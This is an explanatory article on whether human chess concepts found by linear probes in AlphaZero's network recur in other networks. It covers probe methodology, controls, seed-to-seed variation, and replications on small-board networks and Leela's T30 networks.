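# Can concept-probing findings in chess neural networks be reproduced across models?

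## What does it mean to say that a chess network has learned a concept?

Concept probing tests whether a neural network's internal computations carry information about an idea that people use. Chess is convenient for this because players have names for their ideas (material advantage, king safety, the bishop pair), and programmers have written many of those ideas as functions that a computer can evaluate on any position. The best-known results come from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) reported that simple models could predict many human concepts from the state of its network, although it had trained on no human games.

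DeepMind has not released that network, so people outside the company who want to know whether chess networks in general learn human concepts have to look for them in other networks. They also have to decide what would count as finding the same thing, which depends on what it means for a network to have learned a concept.

### Engines, networks and search

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. Strong engines usually combine an evaluation, which scores a single position, with a search, which examines positions that could follow. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes both parts in Stockfish, an open-source engine that won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish's evaluation was a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as piece values, mobility, pawn structure,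 king safety and the bishop pair. It used alpha-beta search to explore a vast tree of continuations, dropping any branch that was provably worse than another. The evaluation was accurate only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, so the engine played out exchanges with a small extra search before applying it.

AlphaZero uses a neural network instead of the handcrafted evaluation. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training. AlphaZero's network has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head gives the expected result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). AlphaZero combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position and favours moves with a high policy probability, high values so far,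 and few previous tries. In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and compensated by using the network to direct the search to promising lines.

In each round of training, AlphaZero played games against itself using search, and an optimiser then adjusted the weights so that the policy head better matched the moves the search chose and the value head better predicted the actual results. This training did not reward the network for resembling a human player.

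AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers between the input and the two heads. Each layer takes the numbers from the one before, computes a correction and adds it to them. Concept probing examines a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given position. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search, so their results describe what it computes in a single pass. This can differ from what the whole engine works out over hundreds of simulations. Engines also divide the work between network and search differently. If the search has a separate routine for exchanges, the network has less need to look ahead by itself.

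### The networks under comparison

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that set out in 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero's method with volunteers' computers. These play the training games and send them to a central server, which produces new weights. The name "Leela" therefore covers many different networks. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, the early ones were convolutional networks, a design from image recognition that passes small filters over the board, and since 2022 the project has used transformers, the design behind large language models. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examines a recent version that has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and handles each of the 64 squares the way a language model handles a word.

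Stockfish has since acquired a neural network too, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which is small and fast enough to run inside Stockfish's search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that NNUE was trained on evaluations by an earlier version of Stockfish that relied on human chess heuristics.

Ruoss and colleagues built a transformer that plays without search. They took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances of every legal move, and trained networks of up to 270 million weights to predict those estimates. To play, the program predicts the winning chances of each legal move and picks the move with the highest.

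Maia is a family of networks built for a different purpose. Its developers train it on human games to predict the move that a person of a given strength would play, including mistakes. Some Maia networks are tiny by current standards. For example, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a Maia-3 model with 5 million weights.

### Concepts and probes

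McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, chosen by the researcher, that assigns a number to each input of the network. In their example, the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as the difference in the number of pawns or a mobility score for how freely the pieces can move, take a range of values. Many of the concepts came from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

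This narrow definition is useful because a computer can evaluate such a function on a hundred thousand positions, and the function stays the same whichever network a researcher studies. But it leaves out a strong player's knowledge that the bishop pair is usually an asset, gains value when the position opens up, and is sometimes worth giving up.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept's value from a network's activations. The researcher collects positions, computes the concept's value for each, and records the network's activations at one layer. They then train the probe on this data without changing the network. If the probe predicts well on positions outside the training data, that layer contains the information in a form the probe can use.

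The board position already determines whether a player has the bishop pair, so the network's layers cannot add that information. They can only make it easier to extract for an observer with limited computing power, as McGrath and colleagues point out. The researchers therefore use linear probes, which take only a weighted sum of the activations, because a powerful enough probe could work out the concept from the board alone. Even for a linear probe, the raw input is in principle nearly enough to detect the bishop pair, since counting a player's bishops is itself a weighted sum over the squares of the board. Detecting whether the opponent threatens mate in one takes more than counting pieces. A high probe score is therefore informative only when compared with the score that the same probe reaches on the raw input or on an untrained network.

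### Decodable, used, and the same as a human's

A good probe score supports the claim that the concept is *decodable*, meaning that a simple model can recover its value from the activations. People often report this as "the network represents king safety" or "the network understands king safety", which suggest much more than decodability.

One thing they suggest is that the network *uses* the concept, in the sense that later layers draw on the information when they compute the moves and the value. A probe cannot establish this, since it sits beside the network and reads. McGrath and colleagues say plainly that concept methods of this type show correlation and not causation. To show use, a researcher has to interfere with the activations and check whether the outputs change in the expected way. Their own results contain a case where the two claims seem to come apart. Stockfish has a term called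 "imbalance", a score for uneven combinations of pieces. Probes could predict it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the heads, and it had almost no weight when the researchers tried to predict the value head's output from a handful of Stockfish concepts. The information was available, in other words, and apparently idle. (Only apparently, because an early layer could have turned it into something else that did matter.)

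The phrasings also suggest that the network has *the same concept a human has*, which goes beyond both other claims. Suppose a network tracks whether the side to move has at least two bishops, but ignores the colour of their squares. In real games this almost always agrees with the bishop pair, because a player can have two bishops on the same colour only after promoting a pawn to a bishop, which hardly anyone does. A probe for the bishop pair would score close to perfect, and an intervention might well show that the network uses the information. The network's concept would still differ from the human one, but only positions outside the usual sample would reveal the difference. Subtler concepts like king safety leave far more room for such mismatches, since the function is itself only one programmer's approximation of what players mean.

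Even a long list of successful probes can leave much of a network unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) separates the machine's knowledge, M, from human knowledge, H, and looks for what belongs only to M. Probes for human concepts can find only the overlap between M and H, so a network could pass every probe and still rely mostly on ideas that no player has named.

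A study that repeats a probing experiment on a new network and gets similar scores has replicated only the finding that the concept can be decoded from the network's activations. Claims that the network uses the concept, or that its version of the concept resembles the human one, need to be replicated separately.

### Kinds of repetition

The least demanding test is to rerun the analysis on the same weights. This can expose errors in the code, an unlucky sample of positions or a result that depends on an arbitrary choice in training the probe. It can't show whether the finding holds in other networks, but it comes first because if the finding fails here, there is no established result to generalise.

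Outsiders cannot train probes on AlphaZero, because probes need the network's activations and computing those requires its weights. McGrath and colleagues deposited some derived data, but state that sharing the algorithm's code, the network's weights or the generated representation data would be "technically infeasible at present". Hammersborg and Strümke, who repeated part of the study on Leela networks, call the original results "fundamentally non-reproducible for other researchers" in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2024), and add that training a comparable network takes substantial computing power. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the self-play games and another 64 to train the networks.

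A stronger test is to train a new network in the same way from a different random starting point, or seed. If a concept appears in one run but not the next, it was an accident of that run. McGrath and colleagues compared four AlphaZero training runs on the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening in which many players today regard Black's two main replies as equally good. Two of the networks put about 90% of their probability on moving the knight to f6, while the other two put less than 8% on it and over 85% on moving a pawn to a6. This gives some reason to think that concepts could also vary between runs, but it doesn't show whether the networks' internal concepts differ as much as their moves. DeepMind could study that in-house because it had the weights of every run.

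Cross-network replication tests a finding on a network that somebody else trained. If the two networks share an architecture, they still differ in their code, settings, training games and the people who trained them. Leela makes this possible for AlphaZero because the project released a family of networks with AlphaZero's architecture, along with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A finding that carries over does not depend on anything peculiar to one laboratory.

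The most demanding test uses a network with a different design or a different source of training data, such as NNUE, a transformer without search, or Maia. If a concept appears there too, it probably reflects chess more than one architecture. A failure is harder to interpret because so much has changed at once. A success can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because these networks are less independent of human chess than AlphaZero is. NNUE learned from an older Stockfish full of human heuristics, and the transformers of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish 16, which uses NNUE. If a researcher probes either of them for terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation, the network may have inherited those concepts. Maia learned directly from human moves. Self-play networks like Leela's are better for testing whether a network arrives at human concepts on its own, even when their design is closer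 to that of the original network.

### Why equal strength is weak evidence of equal internals

Researchers who need a stand-in for AlphaZero tend to look for a network that plays about as well. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the share of points each side will score, with a draw counting as half a point. A player with a lead of D rating points has an expected share of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 50% for equal ratings and about 76% for a lead of 200. McGrath and colleagues had AlphaZero's checkpoint at 64,000 training steps play 100 games against the one at 32,000. The later checkpoint won 79, drew 20 and lost one, scoring 89 of the 100 possible points, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 360 Elo points.

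An Elo rating depends only on game results, and it measures the whole player, including any search, rather than the network alone. Ruoss and colleagues entered AlphaZero in a tournament in several configurations, all with the same weights and hence the same activations for any given position. It reached 1777 using only the policy head, 1992 using only the value head, and 2470 with 400 search simulations per move.

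Networks with very little in common can also play at about the same strength. In the same tournament, the largest transformer scored 2299 and Leela's policy head alone scored 2292, a difference well inside the margin of error. The transformer learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games, while Leela's network is convolutional and comes from a self-play project. Leela's network also receives the preceding moves, whereas the transformer in effect receives only the current position. Ruoss and colleagues caution against reading much into direct comparisons between such engines, and their puzzle results support this caution. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the transformer found the full solution in 95.4% of cases and Leela's policy head in 88.6%, so Leela failed about two and a half times as often.

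Networks can reach similar strength even when their training games come from different sources. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that transformers trained on games by convolutional networks ended up virtually as strong as transformers trained on games by other transformers. It is sensible to choose a stand-in with a similar Elo, since a weak network may lack a concept simply because it plays badly. But we can only determine whether two equally strong networks share a concept by examining their activations.

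## How were human chess concepts found in AlphaZero?

McGrath and colleagues had access to AlphaZero's weights, including copies saved every thousand steps during training, so they could test whether a probe could recover a concept from the network, at what depth, and from what point in training. They published the work as a long preprint in 2021 and as a shorter article in PNAS in 2022. Most of the technical detail is in the preprint, and the two versions differ in a few places that matter for reproducing the study.

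### The network and its activations

AlphaZero's network receives a position as a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Twelve grids show the current position of the pieces, one for each type of piece on each side, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. Other grids encode castling rights, repetitions and move counters, and the stack also includes the seven preceding positions. The program always orients the board from the viewpoint of the player to move.

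The first layer turns this input into 256 grids of the same size. Each later layer is a residual block, which computes its correction by filtering the grids twice:

z_l = ReLU(z_(l−1) + g_l(z_(l−1)))

Here z_l is the activations after layer l, g_l is the block's learned function, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every layer produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations for each position, which the probes take as input. In McGrath and colleagues' preprint, the 20 layers are one ordinary convolution and 19 residual blocks. The PNAS article describes all 20 as residual blocks and omits the outer ReLU from the formula. Someone rebuilding the network should follow the preprint.

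The researchers trained this network for a million steps, slightly longer than the original AlphaZero. Each step used 4,096 positions sampled from the latest million self-play positions, and the program ran 800 search simulations for each move in those games.

### Choosing concepts and positions

Stockfish 8's evaluation supplied concepts under 13 headings: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space, and the total score. For many of these, Stockfish computes one value for White and one for Black and takes the difference. Its middlegame threats score, for example, is White's threats minus Black's. McGrath and colleagues focused on these differences, adjusted for the phase of the game, because these are the values Stockfish's final evaluation uses. They chose an old version of Stockfish so that they could relate their findings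 to an earlier book on AlphaZero's chess.

The 116 concepts that the researchers programmed themselves are narrower. Some detect a fork, a pin, or an open file on which both sides have rooks or queens. Many others describe pawn structure.

The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive of human games. They computed the concepts and the activations for every position in those games, removed duplicates, and sampled from the rest. Each graded concept had 100,000 positions for training the probe, 30,000 for tuning it, and another 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of yes and no positions, because otherwise a probe for something uncommon, such as being in check, could reach high accuracy by always answering no. This balancing left less data for rare concepts, and the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

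The probes used positions from human games, although AlphaZero was not trained on any. AlphaZero's own games changed as it learned, so if the researchers had used those, a difference in probe score between two checkpoints could have come from the positions. Because the positions and the training procedure were the same for every probe, only the network's activations varied.

### Training and scoring a probe

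The researchers trained a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. For a graded concept the probe computes

g(z) = w·z + b

where w contains one weight for each of the 16,384 activations and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the same sum goes through a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

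average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(Σ|w_i| + |b|)

over the training positions, where c is the concept's true value. The first term is the prediction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, charges the probe for the total size of its weights, at a price set by λ.

With over 16,000 weights and at most 100,000 examples, a probe without a penalty could fit coincidences in the training data. An L1 penalty tends to set most weights to exactly zero and keep only those that reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty, which is why McGrath and colleagues call their probes sparse. They tried penalty strengths (λ) of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for graded concepts, and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes-or-no concepts, and chose between them on the tuning positions. They used squared error for both kinds of concept. Standard logistic regression minimises log loss instead, so a replication that uses an off-the-shelf logistic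 regression routine for the yes-or-no concepts will train slightly different probes.

On the test positions, the score for a graded concept is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. An r² of 0.75 means that the probe has removed three quarters of the variance, so its typical error is half the concept's standard deviation.

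For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one. On a balanced set, a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and one that guesses at random scores 0. McGrath and colleagues rescale accuracy so that readers can compare these scores with the r² scores for numerical concepts, but the two scales agree only at 0 and 1. If the 90% probe outputs only 0 or 1, its average squared error is 0.1. The variance of a balanced yes-or-no concept is 0.25, so the probe's r² would be 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6, compared with 0.8 for its rescaled accuracy. The scores alone therefore can't show that a network represents "check" better than "mobility".

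### What the controls rule out

The preprint describes two controls. In one, the researchers train the probe on the raw input instead of the activations, to find out how much the network's computation adds. In the other, they keep the activations but replace the concept with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The PNAS article reports that probes trained on the random targets score zero everywhere. No probe can predict independent random numbers on positions it hasn't seen, so this control mainly confirms that nothing leaked from the training data into the test data.

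In PNAS, McGrath and colleagues add a comparison with a network that has random weights. This comparison is more demanding because even an untrained network mixes its inputs into thousands of new combinations, some of which could happen to help a linear probe.

The L1 penalty weakens the raw-input control. Probes could predict each side's piece count from the raw input and from any layer at any point in training. They could predict the difference between the two counts only after training, even though it is a simple subtraction. McGrath and colleagues infer that the penalty restricts the probe to a small part of the input, and that the trained network stores the difference compactly.

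A rough calculation supports them. Leaving kings aside, a probe that counts every piece exactly from the raw input needs a weight of 1 or −1 for each type of piece on each square where it can stand, or about 600 weights. Even at the lowest λ, these weights add a penalty of about 1.8 to the quantity that training minimises. Always guessing the average adds only the variance of the difference, which is small because the two sides have equal or nearly equal numbers of pieces in most positions. The penalty for an exact count can therefore be larger than the error it removes. One side's count varies much more over a game, so an exact count of that side removes more error than the penalty adds. A low score on the raw input thus sometimes means that the penalty kept the probe from using an exact linear formula, even though one exists.

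### Reading a what-when-where plot

For each concept, the researchers arranged the scores in a grid with network depth on one axis and training time on the other. The scores for the raw input (layer 0) and the untrained network (training step 0) serve as controls.

Stockfish's total score is its overall evaluation of a position, combining everything its programmers thought worth counting. Early in AlphaZero's training, probes predict this score poorly at every depth. The probes' accuracy starts to climb substantially after 16,000 steps and levels off at around 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² exceeds 0.75 after ten layers. This is striking because AlphaZero's training never used Stockfish's score.

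Many other concepts follow a similar course. Their scores stay low until about 32,000 training steps, then rise quickly with depth and flatten out, typically past layer 10. Between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the policy head also goes from giving all opening moves about the same probability to giving familiar ones more. McGrath and colleagues trained the network again from another seed and judged the plots to be stable.

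In PNAS, the researchers describe the rise with depth using predictive V-information, which measures how much an observer can learn about something using only a certain family of functions. For an observer limited to linear functions, it is proportional to the r² of the best such function. The sparse probes can only approximate that function, as the piece counts show. On this reading, the first ten or so layers do computation that a linear observer would otherwise have to do itself.

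The role of the other ten layers is less clear. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these layers select moves or compute features outside the list of concepts. They also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using predefined concepts, and most patterns from the later layers remain unexplained. The human concepts in this study therefore describe mainly the first half of the network.

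### Concepts that keep rising, fall, or never appear

In the trained network, the scores for being in check, being able to capture the opponent's queen, and Stockfish's threats all increase over the first few layers. This suggests that the network computes possible captures and attacks early. The score for a mate threat, meaning that the opponent could checkmate the current player in one move, keeps rising throughout the network.

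A mate threat concerns what the *opponent* could do, and anticipating replies helps the policy head match the results of the search. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues conclude that training has led the network to implement "at least a single-move lookahead". The PNAS article more cautiously describes one-step planning as "arguably encoded". The caution is warranted because a probe would also score well if the network recognised common mating patterns around the king without working through any moves.

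The scores for three concepts (threats, the difference in material, and imbalance) peak at an early layer and then drop sharply. A residual block adds to what it receives, so information tends to carry forward unless a later block overwrites or cancels it. To explain the drop, McGrath and colleagues propose that the network uses these quantities in intermediate steps and then discards them, or that it re-encodes them in a form that a linear probe can't read. The probe scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, but they show that probing only the last layer, which is common practice, would have missed these concepts.

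Anyone reproducing the imbalance result should check which Stockfish function they are using, because the caption for the relevant plot has "material imbalance score" in the preprint but "material score" in the PNAS version. The PNAS caption is probably a slip, since the main text of both versions attributes the late drop to imbalance.

Some concepts never become predictable. One, which applies when each side has a single bishop, compares how many pawns stand on squares of the opposite colour to the opponent's bishop. Its score is low even at its peak, and a few other concepts stay near zero at every layer and checkpoint. Pawn concepts are heavily over-represented in this group. AlphaZero may not compute them, but McGrath and colleagues point out that the penalty on probe weights may also lower their scores, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe needs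 more weights to cover them. Other concepts score high everywhere, including on the raw input, so their scores don't show what the network learned.

### When the probe disagrees with Stockfish

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its worst errors. They used the probe at layer 10 of the fully trained network and selected the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

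If Black has just captured White's queen and White can recapture, Stockfish's evaluation scores White as a queen down because it counts the pieces on the board. This doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because its search plays out exchanges before evaluating. AlphaZero's search has no such routine and may use the network to evaluate a position halfway through an exchange, so the network does better if it takes the recapture into account. A probe that predicts Stockfish's score from the network's activations will then give a roughly level score, which is off by about a queen.

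According to the preprint, White can often take the queen in these positions without any exchange, while the PNAS article says that White can recapture it as part of an exchange sequence. The PNAS article also explicitly presents the explanation as a hypothesis. Twelve positions are few, but the researchers say that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not tune the cutoff. The pattern also shows why a perfect r² would not be ideal here, since a network could score below 1 because it evaluates some positions better than the concept does.

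### Predicting the value head from concepts

The probes go from activations to concepts. To find out how concepts relate to the network's verdict on a position, McGrath and colleagues fitted a model in the other direction, from concepts to the output of the value head:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is a short list of concept values, and tanh keeps the prediction v̂ between −1 and 1, the range of the value head. The researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions by minimising the absolute difference between v̂ and the network's output. They repeated this for successive checkpoints. The PNAS results combine three training runs and include 95% confidence intervals.

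In one version, the list contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and the researchers left out positions where all the differences were zero. They divided each piece's weight by the pawn's weight to express its value in pawns. After 128,000 steps, the values had moved close to the conventional ones of about 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

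The other version used six Stockfish scores: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. In the untrained network, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant from 2,000 training steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000, when their probe scores also rose sharply. Imbalance had a small weight at 32,000 steps, but it soon returned to about zero.

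Probe scores for both threats and imbalance fall in the later layers, yet threats help to predict the value head's output and imbalance does not. A late fall in the probe score therefore doesn't show whether a concept influences the output. The regression that predicts the output from the concepts doesn't show this either, because a concept can get a nonzero weight merely by correlating with whatever the network uses.

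Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, separately checked the order in which the concepts emerged. Before seeing the other results, he reviewed games between checkpoints of a single run. The network at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 in all 100 games, which he attributed to the earlier network's crude grasp of material, which led it into losing exchanges. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety, and that by 128,000 steps the network had become much better at judging which attacks would succeed. (The published tally for that last pairing, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, accounts for only 80 of the 100 games.) His assessment matches the regression, with material first and king safety later, although it is one expert's judgement of one run.

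### Sparse probes and subjective concepts

The preprint discusses two limitations that the main text of the PNAS article leaves out. One is that sparse probes can miss information that a network spreads across the board. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one of the network's 256 grids represents queen captures. If the player to move can take the opponent's queen, the grid has a positive number on the queen's square and zeros elsewhere. To detect every possible queen capture, the probe needs a weight on each of the 64 squares, and each weight adds to the penalty. Queens get captured on some squares far more often than on others, so the probe may keep weights only for the common squares. It will then miss every capture on the other squares and score below 1, even though the network has complete information about whether a queen capture is possible.

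This also affects comparisons between networks. If one network encodes a concept in a few activations and another spreads the same information over the board, sparse probes will score the first higher. McGrath and colleagues consider some form of sparsity essential with so many activations, but expect that better probes are possible. One alternative they mention is minimum description length probing, which also accounts for the amount of information needed to describe the probe. Others have since raised wider doubts about probing, and *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, by Pálsson and Björnsson, tested its reliability in chess.

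The other limitation is that some concepts depend on judgement as well as fact. Whether both sides have a rook or queen on an open file is a matter of fact, but Stockfish's threats score gives each threat a number of points that reflects its programmers' judgement. If a probe predicts the score poorly, the network may have failed to detect the threats, or it may have detected them all and weighed them differently. The probes' high scores for queen captures and mate threats suggest that AlphaZero's network detects at least some threats. To find out whether it weighs them differently from Stockfish, a researcher would have to probe for the individual threats separately from the points Stockfish gives them.

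## Do the AlphaZero findings reappear when a network of the same design is trained again?

McGrath and colleagues could test directly whether the AlphaZero findings reappear, because they could train the network again from a new seed. Outside researchers had to use other networks. Patrik Hammersborg and Inga Strümke, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, first trained small networks on small boards and then probed full-size networks from the Leela project.

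### A second AlphaZero run

McGrath and colleagues did their main probing analysis on one training run, seed 3, and then applied the same method to another, seed 1. A new seed changes the network's starting weights and the games it learns from, because AlphaZero chooses the first 30 plies of each self-play game partly at random (a ply is one move by one side) and adds noise to the policy head's probabilities.

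The preprint's appendix has what-when-where plots for this second run, covering the same groups of concepts as the first: 93 functions from Stockfish 8 and the 116 that the researchers wrote themselves. McGrath and colleagues report that the two sets of plots match and call the consistency "remarkable", but they don't measure the agreement. A concept that reached an r² of 0.6 in one run and 0.7 in the other could easily be counted as a match.

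Two runs is also a small sample. If only 70% of training runs produced a given concept, there would still be a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that both runs showed it, and its unreliability would go unnoticed. Testing many concepts partly makes up for this. Suppose that 20 of the 209 concepts each appeared in only half of all runs. Each would have an even chance of appearing in one run and not the other, so if the concepts were independent, the chance of seeing no mismatch among the 20 would be about one in a million. The true chance is higher because the concepts overlap, and many are the same Stockfish term computed for a different side or phase of the game. Still, the plots from the two runs would be unlikely to match throughout if many concepts depended on the seed.

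McGrath and colleagues measured the spread between runs for one analysis, the regression that predicts the value head's output. They based its confidence intervals on three seeds, with three samples from each, so the regression is better supported than the plots on this point. But if the calculation treated the nine samples as independent, the intervals are too narrow, since samples from one run probably resemble each other more than samples from different runs do.

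### Openings that change with the seed

The networks' choice of moves varied much more. McGrath and colleagues report the probabilities that four runs gave to Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5). Two runs favored moving the knight to f6 (92.8% and 88.9%) over moving the pawn to a6 (2.0% and 4.6%). The other two favored the pawn move (89.2% and 85.8%) over the knight move (5.5% and 7.7%). No run gave a third reply, bishop to c5, more than 1.3%.

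McGrath and colleagues found many other positions in which the preferred line depended on the training run. They add that the split over the Ruy Lopez supports the view of human experts that neither reply is clearly better. They were surprised that each network favored one reply so strongly when the two are about equally good.

The way AlphaZero trains could plausibly explain this. The policy head guides the search and is then trained to match it, so each round of training can strengthen a slight early preference for one of two equally good moves, and the game results don't correct it. The researchers observed that the preference forms quickly and early in training, but they didn't test this explanation.

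The range of likely first moves did narrow to a similar degree in three training runs, even where the preferred moves differed. An untrained network spreads its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves, giving an entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in the three runs, about the same as an even choice among seven or eight moves.

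The differences in opening moves do not contradict the matching probe plots. A probe score averages over 30,000 positions and concerns facts that the position determines, such as whether the player is in check, which are useful to every strong network. The Ruy Lopez result comes from one position with two good answers, and training can lead to either. AlphaZero's own training runs differ in this way, so opening moves are a poor test of replication.

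The preprint does not establish whether two networks with opposite openings gave the same plots, because it identifies the probed runs as seeds 1 and 3 but labels the runs in the opening table "left", "centre", "right" and "additional". If two such networks did give the same plots, the plots would clearly not reflect that kind of difference.

### Networks for smaller boards

Outside DeepMind, the first obstacle was the amount of computation required. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, cite an estimate of 44 million self-play games for AlphaZero. To make the problem smaller, they wrote a chess program that accepts any board size and trains a network by self-play with Monte Carlo tree search.

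One network learned Silverman chess, on a 4 × 5 board, from 25,000 games, and the other learned Los Alamos chess, on a 6 × 6 board, from 200,000. Only the 6 × 6 network had AlphaZero's skip connections, which carry each layer's input forward. Both were far narrower than AlphaZero, with 32 and 64 filters per layer compared with its 256.

The researchers probed for four yes-or-no concepts: a material advantage, a mate threat, being in check, and being able to capture the opponent's queen. They used the same kind of sparse probe as McGrath and colleagues, with a penalty strength (λ) of 0.01 and half a million positions for each concept. No archive of human games exists for such boards, so they took the positions from games between all the checkpoints of their own networks, adding noise to the move choices for variety.

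In the 4 × 5 network, probes first detected a material advantage, then a threat to the queen at around 30 rounds of training, and a mate threat at around 50. But the score for being in check stayed low throughout, which was unexpected because a player in check has very few legal moves and the policy head has to find them. The result also differs from AlphaZero, where probes detect check well. Hammersborg and Strümke think the cause is probably the small proportion of legal moves on such a board, but they did not test this.

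Weak play is an unlikely explanation. The researchers searched the whole game tree and found that Silverman chess is a draw with best play, and their network drew almost all its games against itself. So a network can apparently play a game very well without encoding check in a form that a sparse linear probe can read. These draws don't prove that the network plays every position correctly, though. It may have settled into safe lines where checks seldom matter, whereas the probe's positions came from a much more varied mix of games.

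The 6 × 6 network learned to represent check, and the score for check kept rising during training. Two other concepts, material advantage and mate threat, were already detectable at the start of training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and to its skip connections, which can carry information from the input through the network even without training. Whatever the cause, a good score for either concept in the trained 6 × 6 network is poor evidence that the network learned it. AlphaZero's design has the same connections and many more filters, so a study of any network like it needs to report scores for an untrained copy.

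Hammersborg released the code as *explainable-minichess* (2022), under the account name patrik-ha, so other researchers can retrain these networks from new seeds with a small fraction of the compute AlphaZero needed. The small-board results also suggest caution in generalising from one network to another, since the same probes gave different results for a concept as basic as check in two networks by the same researchers.

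### Leela's T30 networks as a stand-in

For standard chess, Hammersborg and Strümke used networks that the Leela project had already trained. They chose the T30 family because it has AlphaZero's architecture, though the project has made other networks believed to be stronger than AlphaZero. The published checkpoints also mattered because they make it possible to see when a concept appears during training, while the finished network can only show where in the network it appears.

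The designs match closely, though their descriptions differ in some details. AlphaZero takes 119 input grids, 14 for each of eight successive positions and seven more for information such as castling rights. Hammersborg and Strümke describe 21 grids for each of eight positions, or 168 in total, possibly because they counted the seven extra grids once per position. The 2024 journal version of their paper adds that they use networks that see only the current position "when possible". This probably refers to other networks they trained for the second half of the paper, because removing the earlier positions from a trained network's input would change what it computes.

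The probing broadly followed the method used on AlphaZero. The researchers selected 12 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in training to bring out the early changes. At each checkpoint, they trained probes on the activations after each of the 20 residual blocks, for nine functions. Eight of these were yes-or-no concepts, and the ninth gave every position a random label. This gives 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 scores. For each score, they trained probes with two penalty strengths and reported the higher result.

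Hammersborg and Strümke conclude that all the concepts show "a striking similarity" to the corresponding AlphaZero results. In their plots, the network learns to represent check strongly first, and threats to either side's queen soon afterwards. Concepts involving pawns have higher scores in the earlier layers.

This is evidence that the findings replicate across networks. Simple probes again recovered human concepts from the activations, even though volunteers' computers generated the games and a different team wrote the training code. In particular, the weak representation of check in the 4 × 5 network did not recur on the full board. "Striking similarity" is a stronger claim, which depends on how much the two sets of plots have in common and how many ways they could have differed.

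### Which findings the Leela study repeated

Hammersborg and Strümke compared the plots by eye. They gave no measure of agreement and no example of a dissimilar plot. They also tested only eight real concepts, compared with 209 in the AlphaZero study, and some of the eight have no exact counterpart among the 209.

| Concept in the Leela study | Closest AlphaZero concept | Difference |
|---|---|---|
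| The player is in check | The same | None apparent |
| The player can capture the opponent's queen | The same | None apparent |
| The opponent threatens the player's queen | The same | None apparent |
| The player has two pawns on one file | The same | None apparent |
| The opponent has two pawns on one file | The same | None apparent |
| Both sides have rooks on an open file | Both sides have a rook or queen on an open file | AlphaZero's version includes queens |
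| The player has more pieces than the opponent | Difference in the number or value of the pieces | AlphaZero's versions are graded |
| "Checkmate is available" | The opponent could mate in one if it were the opponent's turn | Unclear which side gives mate |

The material row matters most for comparing scores. McGrath and colleagues scored their graded versions of the concept by r², whereas Hammersborg and Strümke scored a yes-or-no version by rescaled accuracy. A probe can identify which side is ahead without measuring by how much, so equal scores would not mean equal information.

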